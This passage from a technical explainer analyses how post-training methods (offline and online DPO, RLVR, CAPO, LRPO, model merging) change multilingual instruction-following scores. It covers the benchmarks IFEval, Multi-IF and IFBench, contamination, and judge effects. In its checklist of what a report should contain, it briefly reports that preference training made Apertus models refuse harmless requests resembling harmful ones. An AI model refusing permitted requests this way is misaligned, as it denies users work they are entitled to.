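|---|---|---|
| Five wordings | 84%, 81%, 80%, 79%, 76% | 79%, 75%, 74%, 71%, 71% |
| Mean | 80% | 74% |
| Worst | 76% | 71% |
| Spread | 8 points | 8 points |

The 6-point language gap is smaller than the spread within either language. A benchmark with one wording per language could have shown anything from a 13-point lead for English to a 3-point lead for Hindi. A 6-point gap on such a benchmark would have been weak evidence that language caused the difference.

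With five wordings in each language, the evidence is stronger, because the means vary less than the individual scores. If $s_E^2$ and $s_H^2$ are the variances of the scores in the two languages, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about

$$2.3\sqrt{\frac{s_E^2+s_H^2}{5}}$$

The variances here are 8.5 and 11, which gives a margin of 4.6 points. The true gap is probably between 1 and 11 points, so English seems to have an advantage, though it may be very small. A gap smaller than the spread is therefore a reason to distrust a comparison based on single wordings, but it doesn't prove that the languages are equal.

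The multiplier of 2.3 is for five wordings per language and would be larger with fewer. The margin also depends on the wordings being a fair sample of how people phrase the constraint. It doesn't fully cover the uncertainty from having a limited number of requests. A tester can estimate that uncertainty by resampling the requests, keeping all the wordings of each one together.

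## Measuring what finetuning and preference training change in each language

Further training can change how well a model follows instructions in every language it writes, and may improve it in some languages while making it worse in others. A developer who finetunes a model on Finnish examples needs to know how its instruction-following changed in Finnish, in English, and in languages that weren't in the examples. Comparing two versions of one model on the same prompts is easier than comparing two languages, because an unusually hard prompt is hard for both versions. It is harder to work out which part of the training caused a change.

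### Isolating one change

If $S_\ell$ is a model's score in language $\ell$, the gain from training is

$$G_\ell=S_\ell^{\text{after}}-S_\ell^{\text{before}}$$

The gap between English and that language grows by $G_{\text{English}}-G_\ell$, so it can widen even when both languages improve.

To credit a gain to one method, a tester should start every version from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and change only one stage of the training that follows. Each version should also get the same amount of training. If one version trains on 5,000 English examples and another on the same examples plus 5,000 Finnish ones, any gain in the second could come from the Finnish data or from having twice as much training.

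The versions then need the same prompts, checkers and decoding settings, including whether the model writes out its reasoning first. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, tested the effect of including written-out reasoning in SFT examples. When the model trained on these examples reasoned before answering, it scored 12 to 14 points lower on IFEval and Multi-IF than a version trained without reasoning, mostly because about a quarter of its reasoning became repetitive and never finished. With reasoning switched off, the two versions' average scores on text tasks hardly differed.

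The results should cover both seen and unseen languages. An unseen language is one absent from the training data for the stage being tested, though the model's pretraining data usually included it. The paired tests for comparing languages also work for comparing two versions of a model, but they don't account for random variation between training runs. Estimating that variation requires training each version more than once.

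### Offline DPO, online DPO and RLVR on Apertus 1.5

Xu, Turki and colleagues ran a comparison close to this design on Apertus 1.5, an open model family led by two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model in four ways, each starting from the same SFT checkpoint.

One method was offline DPO, in which the team collects all the response pairs before training starts. The responses came from 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. A judge model graded them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair, giving about 246,000 pairs.

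Online DPO creates its preference pairs during training. For each batch of prompts, the current version of the model writes several responses, a judge grades them, and the best and worst become a pair. DPO then updates the model on these pairs before the next batch. The pairs therefore contrast the model's own good and bad answers, including mistakes it has recently started to make.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
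|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did about as well as RLVR on IFEval, although it used no checkers and its judge graded only helpfulness. The 0.3-point difference equals about two of IFEval's 541 prompts.

The two methods also seem to correct partly different failures. On IFEval, online DPO alone cut the failure rate from 19.8% to 13.9%, and RLVR alone cut it to 14.2%. If each method removed the same share of failures with or without the other, using both would give a failure rate of 10.0%, close to the observed 10.4%. On Multi-IF, the same calculation predicts 12.2%, but the observed rate was 15.5%, so the methods overlap more there. The comparison isn't exact, because online DPO used eight responses per prompt on its own and 12 after RLVR.

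Xu, Turki and colleagues conclude that the benefit of DPO on IFEval depends on training with the model's own responses. That is plausible, but their offline and online recipes also differ in other ways. For their larger model, they report that the offline recipe used a bigger judge, four grading criteria instead of one, a lower learning rate and a form of DPO that adjusts for response length. Running offline DPO on responses from the SFT checkpoint, with the same judge and settings as online DPO, would show how much these differences matter.

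IFEval can't measure how far the gains extend beyond its own constraint types, because the training data included them. The team added constraints from IFEval, and from a training set by Pyatkin and colleagues, to prompts for both SFT and RLVR. RLVR used 80,000 instruction-following prompts. The team also used IFEval and Multi-IF to guide development decisions, which favours recipes that suit those two tests. Measuring compliance with new constraint types requires a separate test, such as the one on which Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with RLVR.

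The single Multi-IF score also combines eight languages and three turns. If each language has equal weight, the 7.4-point gain from online DPO could come from a gain of 7.4 points in every language, or from gains of 9.2 points in seven languages and a loss of 5 points in Hindi. Uneven gains are plausible because the judge that chose the training pairs may be less accurate in some languages than in others. The gain could also come mostly from one turn.

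Even the same model can score differently in different evaluations. The finished 8B model, which had one more short training stage, scored 90.0 on IFEval in the stage-by-stage comparison but 87.1 in the comparison with other developers' models. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from adding online DPO to RLVR. A before-and-after comparison should therefore take both scores from the same evaluation.

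On the 70B model, online DPO straight after RLVR led to short, brittle responses, so the team added a stage of offline DPO between the two. After both DPO stages, the model's scores on IFEval and Multi-IF were within about 1 point of its scores after RLVR. Its average response grew from 253 to 495 tokens, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.9% to 59.4%.

### Gains in individual languages

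Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, report M-IFEval results for each language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 pairs of translations from English into eight languages. The preferred response in each pair was a machine translation that a person had corrected, and the rejected one was the uncorrected version. French, Spanish and Japanese weren't among the eight languages.

CAPO is a variant of DPO that aims to learn more from pairs in which one response is clearly better. It drops the reference model and trains the model to increase

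$$\beta\left[\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)\right]+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w)}{\log\pi(y_l)}$$

Here $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. Pokharel and colleagues describe the ratio as growing when the model strongly favours the preferred response. In the printed formula it shrinks, because the logarithm of a probability is negative. For example, if the logarithm is −10 for the preferred response and −20 for the rejected one, the ratio is 0.5, whereas equal probabilities give a ratio of 1. Either the code differs from the printed formula, or the new term counteracts the rest of the formula.

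| Language | Strict, DPO | Strict, CAPO | Loose, DPO | Loose, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46% | 47% | 60% | 63% |
| Spanish | 56% | 55% | 68% | 69% |
| French | 46% | 48% | 63% | 64% |
| Japanese | 23% | 29% | 41% | 43% |

Pokharel and colleagues say that CAPO consistently beats DPO, but CAPO scored lower than DPO in Spanish under strict scoring. The largest difference, CAPO's 6-point lead in Japanese, is about ten prompts if these are prompt-level scores. That lead falls to 2 points under loose scoring, so much of it probably comes from details that loose scoring doesn't penalize, such as an opening remark. The comparison also leaves out the model before training, so it can't show whether either method improved instruction following.

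The same paper does report the original model's scores on MT-Bench, a test in which a judge grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10. DPO barely changed the average over seven languages (7.03 to 7.09). It raised the Spanish score by 0.34 and lowered the German score by 0.42, although German was in the training data and Spanish wasn't. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each language had only 80 prompts.

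*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) gives separate averages for seen and unseen languages. Its method, LRPO, builds on GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO has the model write a group of responses to each prompt, then makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable. In LRPO, the group can include responses in several languages, and a component called a router learns which languages earn the highest rewards for each topic and region. The reward depends on a response's similarity to a reference answer and is zero if the response is in the wrong language.

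The tests covered knowledge, mathematics and open questions, not compliance with constraints. The table gives the change from the starting model in points.

| Model | DPO, seen | DPO, unseen | GRPO, seen | GRPO, unseen | LRPO, seen | LRPO, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.7 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +0.9 | +5.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

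Qwen's large gain from LRPO was almost entirely in languages seen in training, while Llama and Gemma gained slightly more in unseen ones.

The Qwen result also shows why a comparison should change one stage at a time. Before LRPO, the model had a short SFT stage that taught it to answer in a requested language. GRPO doesn't need that stage and appears to have been run without it. SFT alone raised the average in seen languages by 2.8 points, almost exactly LRPO's lead over GRPO. Without SFT, LRPO scored 35.3 in seen languages and 19.2 in unseen ones, close to GRPO's 35.1 and 19.4. GRPO might have matched LRPO if it had started from the same SFT.

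### How a second judge changes the gains

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports win rates for each language. The researchers trained two models, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, with offline DPO on the models' own responses. Each model generated 64 responses to every prompt in seven languages, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. Each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and one that scored about two standard deviations below the average.

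The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting version on 498 open-ended prompts per language, after controlling for response length. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Language | EuroLLM, Qwen judge | EuroLLM, Magistral judge | Aya, Qwen judge | Aya, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8% | 51.1% | 61.0% | 49.3% |
| Dutch | 58.4% | 55.2% | 66.3% | 53.7% |
| English | 54.9% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 47.4% |
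| French | 58.3% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| German | 56.8% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Italian | 54.5% | 53.9% | 60.7% | 50.4% |
| Spanish | 57.0% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 54.9% |
| Average | 56.2% | 54.2% | 61.0% | 51.8% |

The language in which EuroLLM improved most depends on the judge. English has the highest win rate with the Magistral judge but one of the lowest with the Qwen judge. Aya's average lead over its starting version falls from 11.0 points to 1.8 when Magistral is the judge, and in Danish and English the trained model loses slightly more often than it wins.

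A less accurate judge should measure a smaller lead. On a multilingual test with known better responses, the Qwen judge chose correctly 90.8% of the time and Magistral 78.9%. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and its errors are random, a true lead over 50% is multiplied by $2a-1$. Magistral should therefore measure about 71% of the lead that Qwen does. That predicts 4.4 points for EuroLLM, close to the observed 4.2, but 7.8 for Aya, far above the observed 1.8.

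The reward model that selected the training pairs was built on a Qwen model, which may explain the rest. Training may have taught Aya to give the kinds of answers that Qwen models rate highly. A third judge from another model family, or a sample of human comparisons, would help test this.

Zhang and colleagues also tried online DPO, only in Danish, and it did no better than offline DPO on ordinary language tasks. This result may differ from Apertus's because Zhang and colleagues' offline pairs already came from the model being trained. When EuroLLM was trained on Aya's responses instead, its average gain on those tasks across the seven languages fell from 0.4 to 0.2 points. That difference is too small to show whether a model needs to learn from its own responses.

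### Training with little native data

Many languages have few native examples of instructions and good responses. *Got Compute, but No Data* used Poro 34B, a model trained mainly on English, Finnish and code, to translate English examples into Finnish. The study then trained Poro on different mixtures of examples and measured its strict instruction-level accuracy on IFEval in both languages.

| Training | English | Finnish | Responses in Finnish |
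|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on English only | 36.4% | 31.4% | 47.5% |
| SFT on English and about 400 Finnish examples | 40.0% | 32.7% | 90.0% |
| SFT on English and all 4,399 Finnish examples | 40.0% | 34.5% | 95.7% |
| Full SFT, then DPO in English | 43.6% | 36.7% | 94.7% |
| Full SFT, then DPO in Finnish | 41.8% | 36.0% | 95.5% |
| Full SFT, then DPO in both | 44.7% | 37.8% | 95.5% |

Adding 400 Finnish examples raised Finnish accuracy by only 1.3 points, but it nearly doubled the share of responses in Finnish. Most of this improvement did not show up in accuracy because many checkers accept an English response to a Finnish prompt. If a response also had to be in Finnish to count, accuracy would have risen from about 15% to 29%, assuming compliance was equally common in Finnish and other responses.

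All three kinds of DPO improved scores in both languages but widened the gap between them. The gap was 5.5 points after full SFT and 6.9 after DPO in either English or both languages. Training on both languages gave the best scores, but used nearly twice as many pairs as training on English alone.

The smaller differences are uncertain. With 20% of the Finnish examples, Finnish accuracy was 28.6%, lower than with none. English accuracy ranged from 37.7% to 40.0% across the mixtures that included Finnish, even though they all had the same English examples. The evidence that 400 Finnish examples are nearly as good as 4,399 is therefore weak for accuracy but stronger for response language.

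Merging avoids the need for instructions in the target language altogether. Valero and colleagues trained base models on ordinary Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish text, then combined each one's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of an existing instruction-following model. Their main method took a weighted average. Another method, task arithmetic, adds together the changes that each model made to the original base model:

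$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+w_1(\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_0)+w_2(\theta_{\text{language}}-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original model's weights, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much of each change to keep. The table averages each model's results over the four languages. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

| Model | Multiple choice | Translation, BLEU | IFEval |
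|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before merging | 56.0% | 19.7 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, weighted average | 60.8% | 23.0 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, task arithmetic | 58.7% | 24.4 | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before merging | 59.8% | 22.0 | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weighted average | 63.8% | 24.6 | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, task arithmetic | 63.6% | 24.6 | 45.6% |

All of these merges did well on tests of knowledge and translation, but some weakened instruction-following. Weighted averaging lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 13 points, while task arithmetic preserved its instruction-following ability. Both methods lowered Llama's average score by 7 to 8 points, though task arithmetic raised its Basque score from 40.2% to 50.7% and lowered its Galician score from 58.7% to 35.0%. Valero and colleagues conclude that no merging method is best for every language and model. Their scores aren't comparable with most published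 IFEval results because each prompt included five worked examples.

### Transfer between languages and its limits

Developers often have good training data only in English, so they want to know how much English training helps other languages. As *Got Compute, but No Data* recounts, studies from 2024 found that SFT in one language improved instruction following in others, and that the effect depended on how much multilingual text the model had already been trained on. A 2023 study of preference training in 26 languages found slight improvements over SFT. Those experiments used models that are now several generations old.

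More recently, Zhang and colleagues compared training EuroLLM on English data with training it on translated data, testing it on ordinary language tasks. Across six languages other than English, SFT lowered scores by an average of about 3.6 points with translated data and 1.8 with English data. DPO raised them by an average of about 0.9 points with translated data and 0.4 with English data. The larger DPO gain from translated data came entirely from Italian. Averaged over the other five languages, English data did slightly better.

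In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study of transfer in reinforcement learning. They trained nine models with GRPO in each of 11 languages, using mathematics and logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. The table shows average gains on new examples of the same kinds of puzzle, for models rewarded for reasoning in English.

| Test language | Gain from training in English | Gain from training in the test language |
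|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 points | 25.6 points |
| Chinese | 20.5 points | 27.5 points |
| Telugu | 18.9 points | 31.2 points |
| Swahili | 17.3 points | 32.2 points |

Training in English improved French scores 85% as much as training in French did, but improved Swahili scores only 54% as much as training in Swahili did. On kinds of puzzle that weren't in the training data, gains were smaller and the training language mattered less. For example, French scores on these puzzles rose by 8.8 points after training in English and 8.7 after training in French.

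These averages hid severe losses for some models. Three Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained improved slightly on easy mathematics but fell on hard mathematics, by 12 to 16 points in the language they were trained in and by 14 to 21 points in other languages. Training in English largely prevented these losses. Training in Swahili or Telugu also made the same models worse at puzzles with English content when they were tested in other languages, though their performance in the training language held up.

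Dobler and colleagues trained each version once and used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so another training setup might avoid some of the losses. Their study tested reasoning, not compliance with word limits or formats, so it doesn't show that RLVR on constraints causes the same losses, but it's a good reason to check for them.

Similar trade-offs do appear in instruction-following scores. Valero and colleagues tested a Llama model that another team had trained on Basque text and instructions at the same time. Compared with the standard Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 6.6 points higher on IFEval in Basque, but testing in other languages revealed drops of 10.3 points in Galician, 6.8 in Spanish and 5.3 in Catalan.

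### Why win rates and constraint accuracy disagree

Win rates and constraint accuracy often respond to different stages of training. The next table shows how many points each stage added to the Apertus models' scores. The 8B model's last stage trained it to follow the developers' written principles, using a judge's comments on its responses.

| Stage added | IFEval | Multi-IF | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
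| 8B, RLVR | +5.6 | +9.0 | +0.6 |
| 8B, online DPO | +3.8 | +1.5 | +12.1 |
| 8B, written principles | +0.4 | +0.5 | +10.0 |
| 70B, RLVR | +7.3 | +8.3 | +3.3 |
| 70B, offline then online DPO | −1.0 | −0.6 | +33.5 |

Constraint accuracy changes only when a response goes from failing to passing, or the reverse. A judge compares the two responses to every prompt, even when both comply, and may prefer one for its detail, tone or length. The following invented results for 200 Hindi prompts show how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

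| Which version met every constraint | Prompts | Wins for the trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 130 | 91 |
| Only the original | 20 | 8 |
| Only the trained version | 10 | 9 |
| Neither | 40 | 26 |

The trained version won 134 of 200 comparisons, or 67%. But it met every constraint on 140 prompts, compared with 150 for the original, so prompt-level accuracy fell from 75% to 70%. The judge preferred the trained version on eight prompts where only the original met every constraint.

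Publishing this breakdown for each language makes such a disagreement easy to interpret. Wins among the 130 prompts where both versions complied suggest better writing or a judge biased toward longer answers. Wins where only the original complied suggest the judge is overlooking constraints.

The prompts may also differ between the two tests. AlpacaEval's prompts are in English, and most have no explicit constraints. The 33.5-point rise for the 70B model therefore doesn't measure its compliance in Hindi, and some of the rise may be due to the doubling in response length.

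### What a report of a gain should contain

A reader can judge a claimed gain if the report includes:

- The scores before and after training in every tested language, with seen and unseen languages marked. The largest loss in any language should appear beside the average gain.
- Everything that differed between the versions, including the number of examples, the languages they were in, any extra SFT, and the judge or reward model that guided the training.
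- Which of the benchmark's constraint types were in the training data, and whether the team used the benchmark to choose between versions.
- Strict and loose scores at both the prompt and the constraint level, and scores for each turn if the test has several.
- The number of prompts in each language that only the old version passed and the number that only the new one passed, which a paired test needs.
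- The number of training runs and the spread of their scores.
- The share of responses in the right language, their average length and the share of refusals. Xu, Turki and colleagues found that DPO and the later stage made their models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a refusal usually fails the constraints too.
- For win rates, the opponent, the share of ties, the raw and length-controlled figures, and results from at least two judges.

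## Testing on constraints the model was not trained on

If a model's IFEval score rises after training, the model may have memorised leaked test prompts, been trained on the test's 25 constraint types, or become better at following constraints in general. Only the general improvement helps a user whose constraint isn't one of those 25 types.

### Leaked prompts and familiar constraint types

Contamination means that test prompts are in a model's training data. IFEval's prompts have been public since 2023, so web text may contain them. A search for matching strings would miss translated or reworded copies. Memorised prompts probably explain little of the best models' scores, though. When Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on reworded IFEval prompts, its accuracy was at most 2.6 points lower than on the originals.

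Practice on the constraint types is harder to rule out because it doesn't require a leak. A developer can write thousands of new prompts that set a word limit or ban commas, then grade the responses with IFEval's published checkers. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested them on the other 108, so the test prompts were new but used constraint types seen in training. It also tested the models on IFBench, which has different constraint types. Training used DPO on 12,000 pairs built from the prompts and from variants with one constraint changed. The table gives strict prompt-level accuracy before and after training.

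| Model | IFEval, held-out prompts | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 90.7% | 26.5% → 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% → 88.0% | 22.5% → 36.4% |

Qwen gained 19.5 points on the familiar constraint types and 5.5 points on IFBench. The IFBench gain is about 16 of 294 prompts and could be due to chance. Llama gained more on IFBench than on IFEval, but training on IFEval's constraint types may not be the reason, because a rival method that used its own published training pairs raised Llama's IFBench score by 11.2 points while lowering its IFEval score by 3.7.

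Li and colleagues also tested Qwen on altered constraints, such as "at least 200 words" in place of "at most 100 words". Accuracy rose by 9 to 18 points on four sets of these, so a large part of the gain on IFEval remained when the constraint's settings changed. However, the training pairs included the same kinds of alterations.

### What a translated IFEval can show

Translating IFEval changes the language but keeps the constraint types. Zeng and colleagues adapted IFEval's 541 prompts to 30 languages, and even the half of *IndicIFEval* based on native texts uses six of IFEval's types.

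If a model learns in English to count its words and avoid banned keywords, a higher score on a Hindi IFEval shows that the skill carried over to Hindi, but not that the model would obey a new kind of constraint in Hindi, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Apertus 1.5's gains on Multi-IF have the same limitation, because its training data included IFEval's constraint types.

### How IFBench works

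Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test constraint types that models had not practised. It has 300 English prompts and 58 new types in seven groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | Count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7 |
| Count | 9 | Make every Nth word French |
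| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence N words longer than the last |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with its first word changed |

The team collected ideas for constraints from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a short program could check, and deliberately included difficult ones.

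Outside the custom group, each prompt combines one or two constraints with a real user's request from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The requests came from an unreleased part of WildChat, which guards against contamination. People checked that each constraint suited its request. Like IFEval, IFBench has strict and loose scores. Its 300 prompts cover 58 constraint types, so most types appear only a few times and scores for single types are unreliable.

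The team also released IFTrain, a set of 29 further constraint types with checkers for use in training. The published lists for IFTrain and IFBench overlap, although their types are meant to be separate. Both lists include a type, described in almost identical words, that requires a given keyword at a set position in a set sentence. Other types are closely related. IFTrain has one that forbids using any word twice, and IFBench has one that forbids using any word more than N times. Similarly, IFTrain has a type that requires a palindrome, and IFBench has one that requires ten. For a model trained on IFTrain, IFBench therefore partly measures transfer to similar constraints.

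### How training changed scores on new constraint types

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with RLVR on IFEval's 25 constraint types and IFTrain's 29. The table compares the result with earlier stages of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3, final version | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO, then RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

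Applying RLVR on constraints to the DPO version added 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench. IFEval had less room for improvement, so the larger gain on IFBench doesn't mean the training helped more with new constraint types. The training removed 59% of the failures on IFEval but only 26% of those on IFBench.

The gains also varied between groups of IFBench constraints. Accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1% in the words group, from 35.2% to 64.3% in the format group, and from 13.3% to 36.7% in the sentence group, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% in the count group. At least five of the 13 types in the words group closely resemble constraints in IFTrain. The count group has fewer such types, which may be why it improved less.

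Several experiments changed the training while keeping the test the same:

- **More of the test's types.** The team trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25. IFBench scores depended much less on how many they added.
- **Different numbers.** For a constraint such as a maximum number of sentences, training used limits of 20 to 40 and the test used 1 to 20. This consistently gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well as the same range, and often better.
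- **More constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **Missing categories.** Leaving out the length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out the constraints on capitalisation or format made little difference.

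The last experiment is weak evidence that models learn capitalisation and format from other constraints. Before RLVR, the model already met 94.2% of format constraints and 82.9% of capitalisation constraints, so it had little left to learn. Capitalisation also accounts for only 11% of IFEval's constraints, so if the model had lost its whole 9-point gain on capitalisation when that category was left out, overall accuracy would have fallen by just 1 point. Scores on the omitted category alone would be more informative.

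A higher IFEval score after training can come with a lower IFBench score. The next table compares RLVR on base models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, with RLVR on models that had already been post-trained.

| Model family | From base, IFEval | From base, IFBench | From post-trained, IFEval | From post-trained, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3 if post-trained) | 88.2 | 54.1 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
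| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 53.7 | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 46.6 | 74.5 | 44.6 |

In all three families, the version with the higher IFEval score did worse on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to reasoning. Testing this explanation would require training the same starting model with and without reasoning.

### DPO and RLVR on the same prompts

For a fairer comparison of training methods, the team used the same prompts, constraints and checkers for DPO and RLVR. Five models wrote responses to prompts with up to five constraints, which gave DPO pairs for 31,751 prompts. These are the strict scores:

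| Starting point | Test | DPO | RLVR | RLVR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFEval | 76.9 | 85.8 | 8.9 points |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFBench | 25.2 | 28.6 | 3.4 points |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | IFEval | 79.7 | 89.7 | 10.0 points |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | IFBench | 29.3 | 30.6 | 1.3 points |

RLVR did better in every row, but most of its advantage was on constraint types that were in the training data for both methods. On IFBench, its two leads were about ten prompts and about four prompts, which could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that RLVR teaches particular constraint types better, but weak evidence that it generalises better.

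DPO may also have used easier training examples. It needs at least one response per prompt that meets every constraint, and only 2% of such responses were to prompts with five constraints. RLVR can learn from a prompt that no other model has solved, as long as the model being trained sometimes succeeds.

These strict scores can't be compared directly with those in the tables above, which are probably loose. The earlier table lists the final Tülu 3 at 82.4 on IFEval, which is closer to the loose score (82.8%) than to the strict score (79.7%) it got in a separate evaluation.

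### Unfamiliar constraints or harder ones?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone can't establish this, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. For example, a person would find it easier to avoid commas (an IFEval constraint) than to write a paragraph in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet (an IFBench constraint).

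Their experiments with a fixed test are better evidence. Training on different numerical ranges lowered scores on the same IFEval prompts, so the difficulty of the test can't be the cause. Adding IFEval's constraint types to the training improved IFEval scores but barely improved IFBench scores. Both results suggest that much of what a model learns is specific to the constraints it is trained on.

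Another result suggests that the difficulty lies partly in answering a request and meeting an unfamiliar constraint at the same time. In IFBench's multi-turn version, the model receives a request and an answer, then has to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. After RLVR on single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.7% on this version and 45.9% on the single-turn one.

To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, a researcher could train two copies of a model, one on IFEval's types ($E$) and one on IFBench's ($B$), and then test both copies on both sets with new prompts. If $S_{E\to B}$ is the score on IFBench's types of the copy trained on IFEval's, the average benefit of familiarity is

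$$F=\frac{(S_{E\to E}-S_{B\to E})+(S_{B\to B}-S_{E\to B})}{2}$$

Each bracket compares two models on the same test, so a difference in difficulty between the tests doesn't affect it. Here are invented results:

| Test | Trained on IFEval's types | Trained on IFBench's types |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval's types | 88% | 77% |
| IFBench's types | 40% | 53% |

Familiarity with the constraint types raises the score by 12 points on average. The two copies of the model score an average of 36 points lower on IFBench's types than on IFEval's, so difficulty accounts for most of the 48-point gap for the copy trained on IFEval's types. Asking people to attempt a sample of both tests would provide a second measure of difficulty.

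### Current scores on IFBench

Leading models score much higher on IFBench than they did at its release in 2025, when GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Grok 4.3 now leads Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. In a May 2026 article, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, quoted an Artificial Analysis researcher who said that the benchmark had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its overall index because it no longer separated the leading models well enough.

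IFBench scores in the May article vary widely by developer. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 all scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score on the overall index, so general ability doesn't explain their difference of at least 18 points on IFBench.

One possible explanation is that some developers train more on constraints that programs can check. IFTrain and the IFBench checkers are public, so developers can now train on IFBench's constraint types just as they did on IFEval's. A score of 83% is therefore weaker evidence of general compliance than it would have been when the benchmark was new. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell whether a model was trained on these types. A small private set of new constraint types would be a better test for a recent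 model.

Some evidence suggests that IFBench measures more than its own list of constraints, but it comes from too few models to be conclusive. Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on both IFBench and ComplexIF, their test of multi-turn conversations. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for strict prompt-level accuracy and 0.93 to 0.96 for the other three scores.

### VerIF and transfer to other constraint types

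*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on a few constraint types does generalise. Its RLVR method, VerIF, uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to judge content and style. The training set has about 22,000 English single-turn prompts, averaging 6.2 constraints each. After training, the SFT version of Tülu 3 rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval's strict prompt-level score.

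The team reports clear gains on most categories of IFEval constraint, including some outside the five types in the training data. This is modest evidence of transfer, because the five types are broad, and length, format and keywords cover much of IFEval. The gains were larger for the trained types, and constraints on how a response starts or ends did not improve.

Their ablation, which removed parts of the reward, is more persuasive:

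| What the training rewarded | IFEval, strict prompt-level |
|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4% |
| Length, format and keywords only, checked by code | 74.7% |
| All other constraints only, judged by a model | 76.2% |
| Both | 84.5% |

Rewarding the model only for constraints that needed a judge raised its score by 7.8 points on a test containing only constraints that code can check. Rewarding one kind of constraint therefore seems to have helped with the other. But the training prompts still contained length, format and keyword constraints, and the judge may sometimes have taken them into account.

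VerIF's gains were much smaller on IFBench. Li and colleagues measured the VerIF version of Tülu 3 at 23.6%, against the 20.7 that Pyatkin and colleagues reported for the model before this training. The two teams may have scored the test differently, but the gain appears to be about 3 points, compared with 16 on IFEval. (The VerIF paper also reports results on an "IFBench", but that is an unrelated test of reward models with the same name.)

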